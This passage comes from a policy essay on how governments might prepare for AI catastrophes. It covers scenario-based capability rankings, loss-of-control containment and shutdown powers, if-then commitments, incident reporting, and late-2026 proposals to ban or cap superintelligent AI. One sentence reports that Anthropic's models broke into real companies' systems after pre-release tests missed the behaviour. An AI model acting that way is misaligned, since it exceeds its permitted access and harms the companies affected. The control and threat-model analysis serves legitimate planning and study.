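The paper also gives a broader formula for tail insurance, with S ≥ 2, but its comparison of the rules uses S = 3.

The "no-regret" rule at the top of the table is weaker than its name suggests. A capability can satisfy it despite significant harm to outsiders, as long as the harm isn't severe. The rule also leaves out a capability's downsides when no crisis comes, because the library contains only crises. For example, an emergency power to shut down data centres might help in most of the scenarios, but its score wouldn't fall even if officials misused it during twenty years without a crisis.

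### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 capabilities but had time to rate only 13, each at most twice. They assigned the ratings themselves, without a panel of outside experts, and say they consider the rankings tentative.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, both forms of coordination, ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, where mobilising institutions scored just 0.04, or about one scenario in 28. Containing AI systems already in use came first under that rule, with 0.32, or about nine in 28. This is quite plausible, because good coordination helps a little in almost any emergency but does not itself shut down AI systems.

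The pilot also suggests that governments would need to prepare early. The raters judged that a government usually could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities in time. Loss of control was the hardest threat to improvise for. In 62% of the ratings for those scenarios, the raters judged that a government would need the capability but couldn't improvise it. The figure was 36% for cyberattacks, where existing agencies could do more of the work.

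Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If this is right, a government can't assume that half the budget buys half the protection. It might train investigators and sign agreements with cloud companies, but still fail because nobody has the legal power to order a shutdown. In the break-even formula, the share of the risk removed could stay close to zero until the government has the last capability it needs.

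Few capabilities counted as tail insurance, meaning that only existential scenarios required them. All of them were forms of containment, applied to computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. But the library has only seven existential scenarios, and another team might have picked different ones.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments start by deciding in advance which institution would lead in each type of crisis, and by checking whether they have good working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators. The pilot is weak evidence for any precise ranking, but the case for these two measures hardly depends on one. Both cost little, and choosing a lead institution in advance could prevent two departments from each assuming the other is in charge during a three-day emergency.

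### Counting scenarios equally is also a weighting

Mengesha and colleagues count all their scenarios equally instead of assigning them probabilities, because they think weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral, since the choice of scenarios is itself an implicit weighting.

Suppose one capability helps in 20 of the 28 scenarios and another helps only in the other 8. The first ranks far higher if we count scenarios. But if those 8 scenarios account for three-quarters of the total probability, the second is three times as likely to help. Ranking the first higher makes sense only if the 8 scenarios are less likely than that, or if there is another reason to prefer a capability that helps in more scenarios.

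The yes-or-no questions have the same effect. One of the questions for loss of control is whether AI has been improving itself. If the library contains every combination of answers, self-improvement has happened in exactly half of the scenarios. Somebody who thinks self-improvement is involved in 90% of the danger, or in 5% of it, should not want to count the two halves equally. Preferring severe scenarios adds a further bias by giving extra influence to the worst cases.

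Planners can also change the answer by splitting or dropping a scenario. If they split a cyberattack on hospitals into a winter attack and a summer attack, it would count twice. Mengesha and colleagues point to the American planning scenarios, which were mostly about terrorism and produced a list of capabilities skewed towards it. The researchers' fixed questions make this kind of bias easier to see, but someone still has to choose the questions.

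Robust decision making also depends on judgments about probability, because an official who leaves out a future as too far-fetched has in effect given it a probability of zero. In the example above, leaving out the fast takeoff without smaller accidents would make the response team alone the best choice, with a largest regret of $5 billion, compared with $8 billion for the signpost plan.

Mengesha and colleagues compared their library with five possible worlds in 2030 that the Government Office for Science had described. According to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), these range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with severe risks. Every scenario in the library could happen in at least two of the five worlds, which is a fair answer to an official who says the scenarios are unlike anything the government has considered.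 But this overlap shows only that the scenarios are possible, and most of them fit the take-off world much better than the one with the slowest progress.

Governments don't need to agree on the odds if one plan does at least as well as another in every possible future. The strong claim about preparing for a fast takeoff is that it meets this condition. Cheap coordination measures may come close, but most choices don't, because funding one capability leaves less money for others. A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, pointed out that plans have to make trade-offs between possible futures, and that any way of settling those trade-offs reflects a view of what is likely.

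Mengesha and colleagues partly concede this, since they say their method ranks priorities but does not set a budget. A government could still test how much its ranking depends on the weights by doubling each threat's weight in turn and seeing which capabilities stay near the top. It would then know which disagreements about likelihood it had to settle and which it could ignore.

### If-then commitments and response plans

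Governments and companies can also postpone part of the decision with the if-then commitments that MacAskill and Moorhouse favour. A developer might promise to protect a model better against theft if a test shows that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Such commitments don't require anyone to predict when the danger will appear. Mengesha and colleagues compare the tests to tripwires.

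Several leading AI companies have adopted such commitments voluntarily. But the thresholds differ between companies, and outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one. Competition also makes the commitments harder to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its policy, under which it would slow down only if rivals had taken measures it could verify. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to be able to check and enforce the companies' commitments, and to make their own.

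Tripwires require less forecasting than a fixed plan, but they still require some. Suppose a test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If one model in five is dangerous, about 82% of the alarms are real. If only one in a hundred is dangerous, about 15% of them are. This difference hardly matters if a company has promised only an extra week of testing after an alarm. But if it has promised to halt development, it would want to know how often it would be stopping for nothing, which depends on how common dangerous models are.

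A tripwire also fails if the test misses the danger, as Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the behaviour that led its models to break into real companies' systems. Officials then need a response plan for an AI that is already out of control. If-then commitments mostly cover what a developer should do before a disaster, so the plan needs to cover what everyone does once one has begun: who detects the AI, who traces its copies, who can order a shutdown, and who restores the services that stop working as a result.

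Governments already require companies to report serious incidents. California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026 and the European Union's since August, and New York's will begin in January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can work out what happened and contain it. Reports are of limited use if the office receiving them can't act on them.

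Britain has begun to fill this gap. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (October 2026) announced work on how to respond to major incidents involving AI agents, which could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually handle. The government is also considering whether to address loss of control through its cybersecurity bill and how companies should report near misses.

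The government is preparing for loss of control even though it still classes AI as a chronic risk. It didn't need a probability to start planning, but it would need at least a rough one to decide whether to keep fifty people on call or five thousand. Near misses could be especially useful because they happen more often than disasters and would give forecasters some of the evidence they lack.

### When preparation restricts other people

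All of these methods are easier to defend when the government spends public money on its own staff than when it stops people from building, publishing or using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to such restrictions on grounds of legitimacy as well as reliability. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that an official who limits people's freedom on the basis of a forecast owes them an explanation, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race, whose tips people can ignore. The official has to get that explanation from the forecaster, and so can't provide one if the forecaster can't justify the probability to a reasonable sceptic.

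Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. A ban on publishing powerful models, for example, would mainly hurt the companies and researchers who rely on them. The government would be asking them to make a sacrifice to prevent something that many of them consider imaginary. Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, especially for policies that require much less sacrifice, such as preparing for economic disruption.

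One reply is that inaction imposes risks on people too. Suppose the owner of an explosives factory puts the chance of a disastrous accident at one in a million, while the neighbours put it at one in a hundred. If the government closes the factory, it acts on a belief that the owner reasonably rejects, but if it lets the factory run, the neighbours have to live with a danger they never accepted, because of a belief they reasonably reject. The government therefore takes a side even if it does nothing. The neighbours could at least move away, which nobody could do if a company lost control of a superintelligence.

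Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government is more responsible for what it forbids than for what it fails to prevent. Otherwise anyone could demand a ban by imagining a disaster. This is a good answer to bare possibilities, such as 5G phone networks causing mass illness, but it is less convincing when many experts in a field consider the danger real. Regulators already make drug companies show that a new medicine is safe before selling it. That rule would be harder to apply to superintelligence, because there is no agreed equivalent of a drug trial to show that it is safe.

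Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Reporting serious incidents probably meets this standard. But the standard is too strict as a general rule, because fire insurance would fail it. Insurance that costs $150 a year does nobody any good if the risk of fire is negligible, and people buy it because they think the risk isn't negligible. A reader of their essay suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Few expensive measures would pass both tests, so for most of them a government has to judge whether the risk is probably negligible or high.

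It seems reasonable to require more evidence for policies that place a greater burden on people. A government could require a month of safety tests before release on fairly weak evidence, particularly if the rule expired after two years unless legislators renewed it. A permanent ban would need a much stronger case. Legislators can give a policy some legitimacy by debating it openly and answering to voters afterwards, even when experts disagree. But a vote doesn't make the danger more likely, and the people who lose the vote are still entitled to an explanation.

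### Two proposals from late 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine Reason (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

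The case for the bill doesn't depend much on timelines, because banning superintelligence sacrifices little until someone can build it, but the pause would sacrifice benefits immediately. Suppose the pause cost Americans 1% of GDP a year for ten years, as much as the largest programme in the earlier table. If the risk of extinction over the decade were 1%, the pause would have to remove about 24% of that risk to be worth it. If the risk were 20%, it would have to remove only about 1.2%. A supporter of the pause therefore has to believe that the risk is fairly high, or value the future much more than in this calculation. An American pause would remove less of the risk if development moved abroad.

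The list of precursor traits raises the same question on a smaller scale. A longer list would catch more dangerous systems before they became superintelligent, but it would also catch more harmless ones. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This would probably cost less, but it would be a good choice only if an intelligence explosion accounts for much of the danger, since it wouldn't stop terrorists from misusing existing models.

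On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, November 2026). This large-scale if-then commitment doesn't require a forecast of when AI will reach a limit, and it puts the burden of proof on the developers. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies less to this proposal because the companies would be restricting themselves, although their customers would still have to wait for better AI and might never have been consulted.

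The limits would work only if companies measured the right thing. Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. A model might then become far more dangerous without reaching the next limit.

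Even with a perfect measure, the companies would have to decide what counts as "adequate". Because no safeguard is certain to work, they would have to decide how large a chance of failure to accept. If one company would accept a 1% chance of losing control and another only Compton's three in a million, they could agree on every limit and still disagree about whether a particular model should be allowed to pass one.
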